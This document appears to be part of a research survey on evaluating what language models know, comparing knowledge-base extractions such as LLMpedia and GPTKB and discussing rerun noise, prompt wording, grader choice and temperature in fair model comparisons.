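The 7.3% overlap looks small partly because it is a share of all the distinct subjects across the three encyclopedias, roughly 280,000. The 20,417 subjects that all three have in common make up 17% of each encyclopedia. Any two of them share more than a quarter of their subjects, with a Jaccard similarity between 0.15 and 0.17.

Three runs of the *same* model would not reach 100% either. Suppose each run produced 120,000 subjects and each pair of runs had a Jaccard similarity of 1/3, about the same as the Babylon reruns. Each pair would then share 60,000 subjects. If the overlaps were random, half of those would also be in the remaining run, so all three would share 30,000. As a share of their distinct subjects, that is

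$$\frac{30{,}000}{3\times 120{,}000-3\times 60{,}000+30{,}000}=\frac{30{,}000}{210{,}000}\approx 14\%$$

Popular subjects tend to come up every time, so real overlaps aren't random. When Giordano and Razniewski compared their Babylon runs in groups of three, the runs in each group shared about 640 names, roughly 20% of the distinct names. The 7.3% should therefore be compared with roughly 14 to 20%. It is still lower, but much of the apparent disagreement could occur without any change of model.

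The noise in the Babylon study was large, so the study doesn't rule out this kind of noise, although Saeed and Razniewski say it does. Giordano and Razniewski found that runs from different seed entities agreed as well as runs from the same one, which shows only that the starting point adds little to the noise.

Another difference is that the Babylon runs ended when the model had no new subjects left. Saeed and Razniewski stopped the DeepSeek and Llama runs at 120,000 articles, when the models had already accepted 396,000 and 498,000 subjects. If GPT-5-mini wrote about a subject and Llama didn't, the subject may have been one of the 378,000 still in Llama's queue.

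Stopping early could greatly reduce the overlap. Suppose three models accepted the same 400,000 subjects, and each wrote about 120,000 of them chosen at random. Each pair of encyclopedias would share 36,000 subjects, for a Jaccard similarity of 0.18, and all three would share 10,800, or about 4% of the distinct subjects. That is less than the 7.3% in LLMpedia, even though the models accepted identical lists. In a real queue, subjects close to Vannevar Bush come first, which should make the encyclopedias more alike. Still, the 7.3% doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from stopping early.

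Running one model twice would be the obvious check, but Saeed and Razniewski ran each model only once at this scale, and their appendices contain no rerun. We therefore don't know how much two GPT-5-mini encyclopedias of 120,000 articles would have in common.

In smaller tests on fixed topics, all models started from the same list of subjects and went at most two links further. Each run had about 1,000 articles. The average Jaccard similarity between the models' entities was 0.19 for ancient Babylon, 0.22 for the US civil rights movement and 0.17 for Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia. These runs also had a size limit, so they have the same problem to some extent.

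Articles about the same subject give better evidence. On 1,000 subjects that all three models covered, the similarity between the entities in their articles was 0.19 to 0.21. The queue can't explain this low similarity, because it doesn't affect which links a model puts in a given article. But this comparison also lacks a rerun baseline, and that baseline could be low. Ten identical requests about Hammurabi gave answers with an average similarity of only 0.23, though that was for whole triples, which match less easily than names.

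Models differ in what they know, as the wide spread of scores on ElephantBench shows. But a model may be able to answer questions about a subject missing from its encyclopedia. The subject can be missing because no article led to it, as with Yahweh in the Babylon runs. All three models reached the Association for Computational Linguistics, for example, but by different routes, and Llama might have missed it if its article on the computer scientist Calvin Mooers had left out the link. Asking each model closed-book questions about subjects that only the other two covered could show whether it lacks that knowledge.

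### Personas, fact sheets and longer reasoning

In the topic runs, Saeed and Razniewski also told the models to write as a neutral, left-leaning or conservative author. They counted words from fixed lists and found the expected differences. On Dutch colonisation, for example, words from a list including "exploitation" and "plunder" appeared 5.6 more times per thousand words in the left-leaning articles than in the conservative ones. Precision differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between personas for the same model and topic.

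They conclude that a persona changes what an article says but not how often it is right. That holds for precision, but the share of claims that couldn't be verified varied more. In DeepSeek's articles on Babylon, it was 20.0% with the conservative persona and 33.5% with the neutral one. These figures come from only 81 and 68 subjects, not necessarily the same ones.

GPT-5-mini also used almost entirely different section headings for each persona (similarities of 0.02 to 0.06), while Llama mostly kept the same ones (0.77 to 0.98). GPT-5-mini might be more sensitive to personas, or it might use new headings every time it writes an article. Ruling out the second explanation would require a rerun with the same persona.

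Another experiment varied how GPT-5-mini prepared its articles. In some runs, the model first wrote a fact sheet about the subject, with a confidence score for each fact. In some, it attached confidence scores to its links. The researchers also compared OpenAI's "minimal" reasoning setting with "low", which allows more reasoning. They checked 500 articles for each combination of settings.

| Preparation | Precision, minimal reasoning | Precision, low reasoning | True rate, minimal reasoning | True rate, low reasoning |
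|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 90.7% | 89.5% | 84.6% |
| Scored links | 94.5% | 92.1% | 89.7% | 85.4% |
| Fact sheet | 96.2% | 93.9% | 93.0% | 89.3% |
| Fact sheet and scored links | 96.3% | 95.3% | 93.7% | 92.2% |

Fact sheets helped in every comparison and cost about a third more. This fits the finding that recalling related facts makes other facts easier to recall, although the model may just have stuck to the safer facts on its sheet. Scored links made little difference with minimal reasoning.

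More reasoning lowered precision all four times. Without any preparation, the share of refuted claims rose from 4.5% to 8.2%. Saeed and Razniewski suggest that longer reasoning adds speculative detail, but they didn't test this. It would explain why reasoning helps with closed-book questions but hurts here, since a question fixes what the model must supply, while a model writing an article can choose safe or risky claims. The effect may not hold for other models. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) found that how reasoning effort affects the quality of open-ended answers depends on the model.

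The top-row result with minimal reasoning used the same settings as the main run, but 4.5% of its claims were false, compared with 1.2% in the main run. This is puzzling because each test encyclopedia had only 5,000 articles, so its subjects were closer to Vannevar Bush and should have been easier. The checking may have differed in some way, so comparisons within the table are more trustworthy than the absolute values.

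### Three versions of GPTKB

The 101 million triples from GPT-4o-mini were the first version of a knowledge base called GPTKB. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the extraction with GPT-4.1. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes version 2.0, built with GPT-5.1. All three versions started from Vannevar Bush.

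| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Triples judged true | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |
| Triples judged plausible | 61% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Entities found in Wikidata | 37% | 43% | 63% |
| Cost | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |

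The method changed along with the model, so the results are not a safe basis for comparing the knowledge or accuracy of GPT-4.1 and its successor, GPT-5.1. In those results, GPT-4.1 appears to cover almost four times as many things but to be much less accurate.

The older versions mostly count names. Version 2.0 tries to count the things behind them. Whenever GPT-5.1 mentions a name, GPT-5-mini sees the triple it came from and the five most similar entities found so far, each with a short description. It then decides whether the name is new. This lets it separate Munich the city from *Munich* the film, and recognise "The Big Apple" as New York. The process reduced 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entities. When Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski identified entities by name alone, the result had 365 members of the eurozone, against 30 in version 2.0. (The real number is 21.)

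The runs also stopped at different points. Both older versions went ten layers deep. In version 2.0, GPT-5.1 was probably asked about only a million or so of the 1.6 million entities it named, because the paper's average of 38.4 triples per entity is the total number of triples divided by one million.

*GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) shows how much the method matters when the model stays the same. It uses Llama 3.3 70B to extract three topics from the earlier Babylon study, with and without the new way of separating and merging names. The Babylon and *Big Bang Theory* figures are averages of three runs.

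| Topic | Entities, names only | Entities, new method |
|---|---|---|
| Babylon | 1,561 | 662 |
| *The Big Bang Theory* | 56 | 171 |
| DAX 40 | 633 | 62 |

The new method gave a tenth as many entities for one topic and three times as many for another. It also made the size of the Babylon extraction more stable, with a standard deviation of 3% of the mean instead of 14%, although three runs are few. Even the "names only" figure depends on the setup. The earlier study got only 737 Babylonian entities from the same Llama model, possibly because it used Llama itself to classify which names belonged to the topic, while the newer runs used Google's Gemma 4.

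The accuracy figures have a similar problem. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that the share of triples judged true fell from 92.8% to 80.0% when the judge did not see the description of the entity. That is only 4.5 points above version 1.5, whose judge also had no descriptions. The first version's 31% is hardly comparable with the other figures, because its judge called most triples plausible.

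Before building version 2.0, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski ran a small test that is more informative about the models themselves. They gave three models the same prompt for the same 100 entities and checked 200 of the resulting triples.

| Model | Median triples per entity | Judged true |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47 | 83.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 33 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 8 | 86.5% |

GPT-5-nano, the smallest model, was the most accurate, but it listed so few facts that GPT-5.1 probably gave more than five times as many correct ones.

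### An audit of version 1.5

In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) checked 100 triples from each layer of version 1.5. About 75% were true at every depth, even though the share of entities found in Wikidata fell with depth. In LLMpedia, by contrast, the true rate fell sharply with depth. This may be because the audit searched the web for the subject and object of each triple, which can turn up support for an obscure fact, while LLMpedia's figures by depth rely on the subject's Wikipedia article.

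The shares of false statements, 19.5% for version 1.5 and 1.2% for LLMpedia, aren't comparable either. This is because the judge for version 1.5 had to label every triple true, plausible or false, while LLMpedia's judge could leave a statement undecided. When humans checked 100 triples from version 1.5, they found 75 correct and 14 incorrect, and could not decide on the other 11.

Accuracy ranged from 67.5% for sports to 75.7% for places. Politics had the highest share of false triples, at 27.3%, with the other 72.7% true and none merely plausible. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that this reflects how polarised political debate is. However, 3 and 8 out of 11 triples would give the same percentages, so the sample may have been tiny.

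They also collected 50 triples that they could not verify. In 32 of them, the subject was real but the object was wrong, often something closely related. For example, the knowledge base lists William McKinley, who represented Ohio's 17th congressional district and died in 1901, as the current representative of the 7th. Another nine triples had an obscure, ambiguous or non-existent subject, and the remaining nine had a doubtful predicate, probably because the program had merged predicates that meant different things.

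The knowledge base is often inconsistent with itself. If one person is the spouse of another, the reverse must also be true, but only 16% of the spouse triples appear in both directions. For siblings, the figure is 23%. At least 2% of the entities are duplicates of another entity under a different name.

A missing spouse could simply be a fact that GPT-4.1 could recall but left out of its list. To test this, Ghosh and colleagues took 100 spouse triples that had no counterpart in the reverse direction and asked the model for the missing name. It gave the expected name in only 9% of cases, gave no answer in 13%, and named someone else in the rest, so most of these gaps were not mere omissions. Some of the original triples were probably false and so had no correct counterpart. But the result also fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that other models were worse at recalling a fact when the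 question reversed the order in which it appeared in their training data.

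## Designing a fair test across models and domains

When two tests of what models know give different results, the cause may be the models, the temperature, the wording, the questions, the grader or chance. Most studies so far have varied one of these factors and left some others unmeasured. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, proposes measuring them together, under the name "total evaluation error".

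### Splitting up the variation

Messing writes each score as a sum of effects. When model $m$ answers question $i$ in wording $v$ at temperature $h$, its score on rerun $r$ is

$$Y = \mu + \alpha_i + \phi_v + \tau_h + \lambda_m + \text{interactions} + \epsilon_{ivhm} + \rho_{ivhm}^{(r)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and the next four terms are the amounts by which the question, wording, temperature and model raise or lower it. The interaction terms cover pairs of these factors. For example, a model may do better on one question than we would expect from its overall ability and the question's difficulty. The last two terms are any remaining effect specific to that combination of factors and the variation between reruns.

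A tester can estimate the size of each term from a small pilot, which puts some questions to the models in every combination of settings, several times each. The pilot then predicts how precise a larger test would be. For one model at one temperature, and leaving out the interactions and $\epsilon$, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rerun}}}{NVR}$$

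with $N$ questions, $V$ wordings and $R$ runs of each. Suppose the pilot gives variances of 0.16 for questions, 0.0004 for wordings and 0.04 for reruns. The square root of the formula is then the standard error in the last column.

| Calls | Questions | Wordings | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 4.9 points |
| 300 | 300 | 1 | 1 | 3.3 points |
| 300 | 100 | 3 | 1 | 4.3 points |
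| 300 | 100 | 1 | 3 | 4.6 points |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 points |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 3 | 1 | 1.8 points |

With 300 calls, the tester should ask more questions rather than reword the same ones. With 3,000, the tester should ask fewer questions in three wordings each, because adding questions doesn't reduce the error from using a single wording. A confidence interval that ignores this error keeps narrowing around a slightly wrong value. Messing shows this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. With a single grading model and wording, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time at 2,000 votes, which was worse than at 100.

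### What the pilot found on MMLU

Messing tested the method on 200 MMLU questions, with four wordings, three models, three temperatures and eight runs of each combination. A second test used 141 responses to requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three models judged whether each response was safe, and these graders are the models shown in the table for that test.

| Source of variation | MMLU | Safety test |
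|---|---|---|
| Questions within a category | 72.2% | 20.8% |
| Models | 6.7% | 43.8% |
| Question by model | 10.5% | 16.7% |
| Wording, with its interactions | 2.7% | at least 12.4% |

These are shares of the error in the final average, after averaging over everything in the design, so they don't show how much a single answer varies. For instance, the question-by-model term is averaged over three models, but the question term is not. Without that averaging, the question-by-model term is about 44% as large as the question term, so which questions are hard differs a good deal between models. This fits the evidence that models know partly different facts.

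Messing then compared ways of using the same number of calls. Based on a pilot with 30 questions, the plan was to add the other 170 first, then more wordings. Asking each question three times instead gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error. Asking as many questions as possible once, in one wording, did as well as the plan until the questions ran out. After that, its error stopped falling, while the plan's error fell to about half that level. The plan therefore halves the error for the same number of calls only when a tester has run out of questions. A tester who can still write new ones should usually do that first.

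In the safety test, using more than one grader improved precision the most. Three graders and three wordings cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one grader and one wording. Adding two more wordings and running everything eight times cut it by only another 5% and raised the cost to 120 times the original. Extraction studies also depend on graders but nearly always use just one.

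Reruns are more useful for comparing two models than for estimating an average score, where Messing's results suggest they are a waste of money. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the benefit for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, using two models that solve about half of them. If each model gets its own questions, a difference has to reach 11 points to be statistically significant. Giving both the same questions lowers this to 8 points, and averaging many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4. Subtracting one model's score from the other's removes the difficulty the questions pose for both, and most of the remaining noise comes from variation among a model's answers to the same question.

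### Why these shares may not hold for extraction

A multiple-choice test has fixed questions with right or wrong answers, whereas in recursive extraction the list of entities is itself a result. Adding up effects also works badly when yields range from 412 to 440,000 entities, because a few runaway extractions would account for nearly all the variance. Taking logarithms of the yields first would help.

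The shares also depend on what the tester measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 answers to each. For the number of ideas, the model accounted for 51% of the variance, reruns for 34% and the prompt for 4%. For the originality of the same ideas, the prompt accounted for 36% and reruns for 11%. The number of ideas is the closest measure to yield in any of these studies, so about a third of the variation in the length of a model's list could come from chance. These figures describe the variance of single answers, so they don't contradict Messing's tiny share for reruns. Some of the ten prompts also differed in more than wording, for example by asking the model to take on a creative persona.

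*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US standards agency NIST, splits variance in a similar way. NIST's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes two things an average score could describe, benchmark accuracy on only the questions in the test and generalized accuracy on all similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The 22 models in the report averaged about 83% on both a table reasoning task and a logical fallacy task, but they answered each table question more consistently. Two topics in a knowledge test could differ in the same way. A model might reliably know 83% of the facts about one topic and have an 83% chance of getting each fact about the other right.

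### The dispute over wording

Wording made little difference on MMLU, where accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across Messing's four versions. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report much larger effects in *Brittlebench*. They altered questions without changing the right answer, for example by adding typos, putting quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, or paraphrasing it. Average performance fell by up to about 21%, and a single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

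The table shows how many points some of the models lost with the worst change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word changes | Characters around the prompt | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

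Picking the worst of several changes exaggerates the loss a little, because one will score lowest by chance. Romanou and colleagues also attribute about half of the variance in most open models' answers to these changes. They ran each version only once, so their estimate includes any differences between reruns, and they call it an upper bound.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from rigid scoring. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates. When they scored Google's Gemma 2 9B on a set of science questions by comparing its probabilities for the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model graded its written answers, the standard deviation was half a point.

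Messing excluded a fifth wording of the MMLU prompt, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Without that instruction, the models wrote longer answers, and many were cut off at the length limit. Counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the share of error due to wording from 2.7% to 70%.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Hua and colleagues tested paraphrased templates, and most of the models in Brittlebench also lost less than about a point from paraphrases, with GPT-5 the exception. The large losses in Brittlebench come from typos and stray characters, which Hua and colleagues didn't test. Some of those losses may still be failures to give the answer letter in the expected form, and regrading the same outputs with a model would show how many.

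Hua and colleagues' evidence is more relevant to factual recall because one of their six benchmarks was SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with open answers. People checked GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 of these questions. For 88% of them, the answers to the 12 templates were either all right or all wrong. Agreement was also high (0.79) on a measure that allows for chance. The researchers had no rigid scoring method for SimpleQA to compare with, so their explanation remains untested for recall. These results, and Calderon and colleagues' finding that natural rewordings made no significant difference, suggest that a tester who grades answers by meaning can mostly ignore paraphrases.

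Brittlebench applies less directly, since none of the six benchmarks in the table requires a model to recall a fact without answer options. Typos might do more damage in recall, where a misspelt name can point to another person. Neither study tested extraction prompts, and Giordano and Razniewski list wording among the choices they didn't vary. Their prompt requests "50 to 100" facts, and a paraphrase that keeps that range would not show how much it affects the yield, so it would be better to test paraphrases and different numbers separately.

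### A procedure for extraction studies

A comparison of extractions could go as follows:

1. Choose the outcomes in advance, including whether a run finishes, and set the same limit on questions asked for every model.
2. Run every model several times with nothing changed.
3. Give all models one shared list of entities to describe, in addition to letting them extract freely.
4. Use the same grader, the same rule for matching names and the same popularity groups throughout.
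5. Change one choice at a time, and compare runs between settings as well as within them.
6. Cross the choices that made a difference, then repeat the test on other topics.

This is affordable for single topics, since the whole Babylon study cost only about $80 in OpenAI fees.

The second step has to cover every model because rerun noise differs between them. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) did this for 12 models and ten survey questions about values. In 49 of 117 valid cases, the variation from random seeds and rewordings was larger than the spread between the models. The runs should also alternate between temperature settings. If all the runs at temperature 0 take place in June and all those at temperature 1 in July, a change the provider makes in between will look like an effect of temperature.

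### Comparing runs between settings

The Babylon study never compared runs at temperature 0 with runs at temperature 1, but the missing comparison is simple to calculate. If $\bar S_{AA}$ and $\bar S_{BB}$ are the average similarities within settings A and B, and $\bar S_{AB}$ is the average for pairs with one run from each, then

$$\text{effect}=\frac{\bar S_{AA}+\bar S_{BB}}{2}-\bar S_{AB}$$

Ten runs per setting give 45 pairs of runs within each setting and 100 across the two. The study reports Jaccard similarities of 0.33 within temperature 0 and 0.32 within temperature 1, which average 0.325. The similarity between the temperatures is unknown, so the table shows results for two assumed values. The last two columns convert the similarities into the share of a run's names that also appear in another run, assuming runs of equal size.

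| Similarity between temperatures | Effect | Names shared within a temperature | Names shared between temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.005 | 49% | 48% |
| 0.20 | 0.125 | 49% | 33% |

In the first case, temperature hardly changes which names appear, but in the second, a sixth of the names in a typical run would depend on it.

To find out whether an effect could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the labels. The 20 runs go into one pile, the computer deals them at random into two groups of ten, and it calculates the effect again. After many shuffles, the p-value is

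$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles with an effect at least as large}}{1+\text{number of shuffles}}$$

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) uses this test for single prompts. It compares the whole distribution of similarities instead of the averages, and it measures similarities within a setting only for the original setting. Averages over both settings are easier to interpret and also work when one setting is noisier than the other.

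The test should shuffle runs rather than similarity scores. Each run belongs to 19 pairs, so one odd run lowers 19 scores, and shuffling the scores would treat these as 19 separate pieces of evidence. An effect of 0.125 would almost certainly be statistically significant, since single pairs of unchanged Babylon runs differed in similarity by only about 0.02. An effect of 0.005 might or might not be significant, but it would be too small to matter. A non-significant result wouldn't prove that the settings are equivalent. As Rauba and colleagues point out, the test can only detect differences that the similarity measure captures. A Jaccard similarity of names, for example, would miss a change in the facts about each name.

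The number of runs limits what the test can detect. With two runs per setting, the four runs can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/3. The minimum is 0.1 with three runs per setting and about 0.03 with four. The Babylon study ran each model only twice, so this test could not have shown a significant difference between any two of its models.

The size of an effect also depends on how noisy the reruns are. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compares how AI agents act when given the same tasks in different languages. For Gemma 3 27B, agreement between languages was about 0.66 at both temperature 0 and temperature 0.7. Agreement between reruns in the same language fell from 0.91 to 0.76, so the gap between the two shrank from 0.25 to 0.12. Someone who saw only the gap would conclude that a higher temperature makes the agent more consistent across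 languages. Dividing one agreement by the other has the same weakness, so a study should report agreement within and between settings along with the effect.

### Unfinished runs, shared lists and popularity

Leaving out runs that never finish removes the clearest differences between models. The tester can compare finishing rates directly. GPT-4.1-mini finished all ten of its unchanged Babylon runs, and Llama 4 Scout finished neither of its two. If the choice of model didn't affect finishing, the chance that both unfinished runs would be Llama's is 1 in 66. For yield and overlap, the tester can save each run's results after, say, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 questions and compare runs at the same point, using the final result for any run that finished earlier.

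Empty answers also need care, because a model that always refuses, or always returns an empty list, gives identical results on every rerun and would look perfectly stable. When two of the models they tested refused some survey questions, Nguyen and Ahmad recorded the variation in those cases as undefined instead of zero, and reported the number of valid cases for each model.

Asking every model about the same list of entities shows what each can say about subjects that its own extraction never reached. When only one model lists a fact, the tester can also ask the others about it in a closed-book question.

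*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends always scoring models the same way. It allows prompts and settings to differ if the aim is to find the best each model can do, but warns against adjusting prompts on the questions that produce the final result. In an extraction, deciding which names belong to the topic is also a kind of scoring. When each model decides for itself, as in the Babylon study, a stricter model looks less knowledgeable. One outside model could decide for all of them, but the result would then no longer show what each model does unaided.

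Two models can appear to differ in stability only because one lists more well-known names. Suppose both repeat 80% of well-known names and 40% of obscure ones when rerun. If half of the first model's names are well known, it repeats 60% overall. If only a fifth of the second model's names are well known, it repeats 48% and looks less stable. The tester can avoid this by reporting well-known and obscure names separately or by giving the two groups equal weight. The tester should sort the names using an outside source such as Wikidata and compare each group only with the same group in the other run.

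The same problem affects comparisons between topics. The DAX 40 runs agreed more than the Babylon runs, perhaps partly because large German companies are better documented than minor Mesopotamian gods. Conclusions about topics in general also need many topics, however many entities each one contains. The study's three topics had Jaccard similarities of 0.33, 0.41 and 0.51. Even if they were a random sample of all topics, the 95% confidence interval for the average similarity across topics would run from 0.19 to 0.64.

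### One choice at a time, then together

Changing one choice at a time takes fewer runs than testing every combination, and it shows which choices are worth more runs. With three models, two temperatures and two languages, it takes five settings: the baseline, two other models, another temperature and another language. At five runs per setting, that makes 25 runs. Testing every combination takes 12 settings and 60 runs.

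A test that varies one choice at a time can't detect interactions between choices. The Babylon study varied the temperature only for GPT-4.1-mini in English, so it can't show whether temperature matters more in Italian or for Llama. Such differences are likely, since Llama-3.1-8B lost twice as many points as Hermes 3 8B when La Rosa raised the temperature for both. Measuring how the effect of temperature differs between two models requires running both at both temperatures. A sensible compromise is to cross only the choices that had a clear effect alone, plus any expected on theoretical grounds to interact, such as model and temperature. Messing found that interactions among three choices were negligible in the safety test, so crossing pairs may be enough.

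### The same temperature in two models

Using the same temperature for two models does not guarantee a fair comparison, because it can make one model's answers vary much more than the other's. Suppose one model gives its two candidate answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives 0.95 and 0.05. At temperature 0, each model gives the same answer every time. At temperature 1, two answers from the first model agree 52% of the time, and two from the second agree 90.5%.

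Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured something similar for harmful requests. Four models responded to 876 requests with five random seeds at each temperature, and a grading model classed each response as a refusal, partial help or full help. Between temperature 0 and 1, the share of requests whose class varied with the seed rose from 4.9% to 12.6% for Gemma 3 12B, and from 5.1% to 23.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of this variation comes from the grader, and the study tested refusal rather than recall, but Llama was much less stable than Gemma at temperature 1 even though the two were almost equally stable at 0.

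Training is one likely reason. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick numbers, found that instruction tuning made the distribution of answers more concentrated in every pair of models it measured.

One remedy is to leave every model at its provider's default, as Haase and colleagues do. They argue that equal temperatures create a "false equivalence" and that defaults reflect how people use the models. This is a good way to compare products, and the only option for models whose temperature can't be changed. But it can't separate the effects of what a model has learned from those of the settings its provider chose.

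Another way to make the comparison fair is to choose temperatures that give the models the same entropy, a measure of how evenly they spread their probability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) does this for Qwen2.5-7B and a version with further training. On one set of mathematics problems, the original had an entropy of 0.47 at temperature 0.6, while the trained version had 0.22. Raising the trained version's temperature to 0.9 increased its entropy to 0.47. On another set, the trained version's entropy at temperature 0.6 was 0.33, so the right temperature probably has to be found again for each topic.

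Matching entropy can also go wrong when the models are very different. In the two-candidate example, the second model would need a temperature of about 7.3 to spread its answers 60 to 40, but a real model would produce nonsense at a much lower temperature. Two models can therefore have equal entropy even though one splits its answers between two plausible candidates and the other mixes one good answer with nonsense.

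*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) instead fits a temperature for each model so that its answers are distributed like those of human test-takers. Larger models needed higher temperatures because they put almost all their probability on one option. Fitting temperatures this way makes sense for imitating students, but a list of facts about Babylon has no obvious human distribution to match.

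Many commercial models don't provide their probabilities, so a tester can't match entropy directly. The tester could instead match rerun agreement, using a pilot to find temperatures at which both models repeat about the same share of their names. This works for testing whether two models list the same facts, but not for testing which is more stable, because the matching removes that difference.

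The safest option for most studies is to run each model at several temperatures, such as 0, 0.5 and 1, and report yield, truth and rerun agreement at each. Readers can then compare the models at equal temperature or at equal agreement. If one model lists more correct facts than another at every temperature tested, the choice among them doesn't affect which model comes out ahead. If the order changes between 0 and 1, a test at a single temperature would have missed the change.
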